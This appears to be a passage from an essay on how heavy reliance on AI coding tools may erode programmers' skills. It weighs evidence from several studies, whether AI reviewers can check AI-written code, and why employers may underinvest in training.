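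The observational study *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those who had qualified for elite student competitions. This is consistent with strong programmers using AI to add to their practice and others using it to replace practice, but people who were improving slowly for other reasons may also have turned to AI more.

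### From writing code to reviewing it

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, which puts them in much the same position as Bainbridge's plant controllers.

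Relying on AI to write code is said to be dangerous because a person has to catch some of the errors, which requires understanding the code and recognising how it might fail. People acquire that ability by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, so programmers who rarely write code will become poor reviewers. Bainbridge reported a similar worry in 1983 about plant operators who had never controlled a process by hand.

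Shen and Tamkin's results give the third step some support, since the people who fixed their own errors became better at diagnosing them. But a reviewer mostly reads code, and reading was the skill AI users had lost least. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with the agent were also not clearly worse at predicting the effect of a change, which is much of what a reviewer does. Neither study measured how many people could find a hidden fault in a realistic piece of AI-written code, which would test the argument much more directly.

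Programmers may also not be moving from writing code to reviewing it as clearly as the argument assumes. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers about how their work with AI compared with their work without it. They reported little or no difference in writing original code or fixing bugs, and somewhat less reviewing of *pull requests*, the changes programmers submit for others to check. They may have counted code that AI wrote at their request as their own, and may not think of glancing over an agent's work as a review. More worryingly, they reported less control over the design of their code and said they more often lost track of what it was supposed to do.

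Reviewers also need time. According to Anthropic's filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague needed half an hour to read one engineer's daily output in 2024, a day's output would now take more than 22 hours to read at the same pace. Even skilled reviewers cannot read everything, so the company has to leave some of the checking to machines or go without it.

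### Whether AI can check AI

One reply to the argument is that a second AI can review the code, since it does not get tired and can read all of it. If 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious error and the AI reviewer catches 90% of these, only two errors are left. It then hardly matters whether a human reviewer catches one or both.

That works if the AI reviewer is as likely to catch one error as another. But suppose that five of the 20 errors come from a misunderstanding that both AIs share. If the reviewer misses all five and catches 90% of the rest, 6.5 errors are left on average. A person who catches half of those leaves about three, while one who catches 80% leaves about one. These figures are invented, but they show that human skill would still matter for errors that the machines have in common. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* was useless for the same reason.

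Automatic tests provide a more independent check than a second AI does, provided that the AI that wrote the code did not also decide what to test. Somebody still has to know what the program is supposed to do, which depends more on knowing the users and the business than on being able to write a loop without mistakes. So the reply succeeds for much routine reviewing, and it changes which human skills are worth protecting.

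### Whether the old skills still matter

Another reply is that losing obsolete skills is acceptable. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree, and give the example of drivers who no longer change gear by hand. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. Most programmers already cannot write the machine instructions their computers run, because a program called a compiler produces them from their code.

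The compiler is a good but imperfect precedent. Programmers stopped reading its output because it follows exact rules and is very rarely wrong. A request to an AI in ordinary English leaves out many details, which the AI has to fill in, sometimes in ways the person did not want. A skill is obsolete when nobody will need it even if the machine fails or disappears. AccComp's accountants had in effect treated their knowledge of fixed assets as obsolete, although they were still legally responsible for the results and their employer could withdraw the program at any time.

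New skills can also replace old ones, though the research that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues review is divided. Sayed found that staff who used company-wide business software did not become deskilled. Orellana found that people who knew less about a task could make up for it by knowing more about the system that performed it. In government offices, greater use of computers went with higher demands on technical and social skills.

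This reply is probably right about total skill, since a programmer who directs several agents has to learn things that earlier programmers never did. But it is less reassuring about failures, because skill at directing a particular AI is of little help during an outage and may need updating with every new model. Similarly, knowing how to work the old program was useful to AccComp's accountants only while they had that program. An understanding of tax law or of how software fails stays useful longer and applies to any tool.

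### When employers will not pay for skill

Even if a skill is worth keeping, an employer may not pay for it. In Gan and Gan's model, managers knowingly let their staff's skills fade when the automated checker was good, which may not be a mistake for the organisation. But an employer underinvests in skills when it ignores costs or benefits to other people.

A simple version of the comparison shows how. Practice is worth its cost to everyone taken together if

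cost of practice < chance of needing the skill × loss that the skill would prevent

but it is worth it to the employer only if

cost of practice < chance of needing the skill × loss prevented × employer's share of the loss × chance that the worker is still there

Suppose practice costs €2,000 a year for each worker, and each year there is a 5% chance that the worker will have to do without AI, in which case the skill would prevent a loss of €100,000. The practice is worth €5,000 a year, more than twice its cost. But if clients would bear 40% of the loss, and the worker has a 40% chance of having left for another firm, the employer's expected benefit is €5,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 = €1,800, so the employer will not pay for the practice. The figures are again invented, and the second formula assumes that the worker would take the skill to a firm that needed it just as much.

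The problem is harder to solve for beginners. Employers used to get part of junior programmers' training for free, because juniors learned by doing simple work that somebody had to do anyway. If an agent does that work for less, the employer has to pay for the training separately. Each firm may then prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere, and if most firms do this, fewer people will become experienced.

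AccComp's managers, by contrast, hardly knew that skill was being lost, so they never weighed the loss and accepted it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in knowledge on a much larger scale. Data on how people use AI at work covers huge numbers of users but records only the skills they already have, while controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. So there is no proof that AI is eroding learning across the population, and no good way yet to find out.

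A single employer can find out more easily by giving regular tests like those Gan and Gan propose, but it would have to supervise them. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After an explicit warning, about a quarter still did.
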